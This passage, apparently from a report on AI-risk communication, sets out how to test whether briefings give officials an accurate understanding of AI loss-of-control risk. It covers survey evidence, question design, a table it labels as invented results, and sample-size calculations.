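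More encouragingly, the review *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control* found five studies in which knowledge was still higher up to 12 months after the training. But those programmes lasted between 14 hours and four weeks, far longer than most officials could spare, and the studies had no control groups. Researchers also seldom check what people do later. *Design, Facilitation, and Evaluation of Tabletop Exercises for Prehospital Mass Casualty Preparedness* (Prashanth, AlRahma and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of emergency exercises. Ten measured participants' reactions and ten measured learning, but only two measured later behaviour.

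### Testing whether officials understood

A test of a briefing has to measure more than concern, as a public event at Harvard shows. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk there and then answered questions and counterarguments. He and the moderator surveyed the audience before and after. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the average estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

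Confidence also rose, most among people who had known little about the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* treats this as a sign of greater clarity, but it could equally be overconfidence. The survey had no question about how a catastrophe would happen, so we can't tell whether the newcomers had learned the argument or only its conclusion. It also had no control group or follow-up.

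A better test would randomly assign people to the new briefing or to a competent ordinary one of the same length. Comparing it with no briefing would show only that people learn from being briefed. Before the trial, a few readers should go through the draft aloud.

#### What to ask

Everyone answers questions before the briefing, immediately afterwards and two weeks later. The delay matters because an official may not need the information until a debate or a vote. Each round should use different questions on the same points, as Sena and colleagues did, because people can remember answers from an earlier round. The researchers should also vary which set comes first, in case one set is easier.

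The main question on mechanism should be open-ended: "How could people lose control of an AI system, and what would have to go wrong?" Two people who don't know which briefing each participant received mark the answers against the expert model. Agree-or-disagree statements are quicker to mark, but many measure opinions. For example, Field asked experts whether artificial general intelligence is "too far away to be worth worrying about", and markers couldn't call either answer wrong.

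Testers should ask people what range of likelihood estimates experts give and, separately, what their own estimate is. Only the first question has a correct answer, so a briefing has worked if people can describe the experts' range accurately, whether or not their own estimate changes. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked voters how likely various AI risks were, they used a slider from 0% to 100% with a mark every 20%. It is hard to distinguish 0.1% from 2% on such a scale, so people should also be able to answer "1 in X".

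#### Checking for false beliefs

The test also needs false statements, some alarming, such as "Nearly all AI researchers expect AI to cause human extinction," and some reassuring, such as "Turning off one computer will always stop an AI system." A supported statement might be "An AI system can pursue a goal its developers didn't intend without being conscious."

The invented results below show the percentage of people who believe each kind of statement before and after a briefing.

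| Briefing | Supported | False and alarming | False and reassuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 50 → 65 | 20 → 40 | 40 → 25 |
| Reassuring | 50 → 45 | 20 → 10 | 40 → 60 |
| Accurate | 50 → 65 | 20 → 15 | 40 → 25 |

The alarming briefing and the accurate one look equally good if the researchers ignore the middle column, but the alarming one has made people more willing to believe anything bad about AI, including false claims.

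#### Checking for disproportionate choices

Researchers can test whether people's policy choices respond to the size of the risk, since support for a drastic policy doesn't by itself prove that someone has overreacted. They ask half the participants to suppose that a panel they trust puts the chance of catastrophe at one in 1,000, and the other half to suppose that the panel puts it at one in ten. Both groups then choose between measures such as incident reporting, independent testing and a permanent ban. Support for the strictest measures should be higher in the one-in-ten group. If it is the same in both groups, people may be ignoring probability.

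The list should include a measure that would do almost nothing about loss of control, such as an age limit for chatbots. If the briefing makes people more likely to choose it, they have absorbed the concern without understanding how loss of control could happen. The list should also include speeding up their country's own AI development, to identify anyone who took the warning as a reason to race.

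#### How many people it takes

Suppose 50% of people answer a mechanism question correctly after the ordinary briefing, and the team hopes for 65% after the new one. By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% "power"). The number needed in each group is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.65 × 0.35] ÷ (0.65 − 0.5)² ≈ 167

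The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. A slightly more exact formula gives 170 people per group, or 340 in all. That is over half the members of the House of Commons, and about twice the number of meetings ControlAI had held by May 2026.

The real number would probably be higher. Zelizer found that briefings spread between people who share an office, so the team should assign whole offices to one briefing or the other. If three people take part in each office and their answers are modestly correlated (0.2), each group needs 1.4 times as many people, or 238. If a fifth of them then don't answer the questions two weeks later, the team has to start with almost 300 per group.

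A longer test reduces the number of participants needed. If the team compares average scores on ten questions instead of answers to one, and those scores have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, it needs about 44 people per group to detect the same 15-point rise, before allowing for shared offices and dropouts. That is feasible for a large organisation, but few legislators will take three tests for people they don't know.

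Staff and former officials must often stand in for legislators when a briefing is tested. Staff are good subjects in their own right, because they read most briefings first and decide what to pass on. Former officials know what a minister can and can't do, but they no longer risk losing office, so they may choose bolder policies. Members of the public are the easiest to recruit and can show whether an explanation is clear, but not whether a suggested action is within an official's powers. Even if stand-ins take the full test, a dozen serving legislators could each spend half an hour reading the final draft aloud and saying where they would stop reading.
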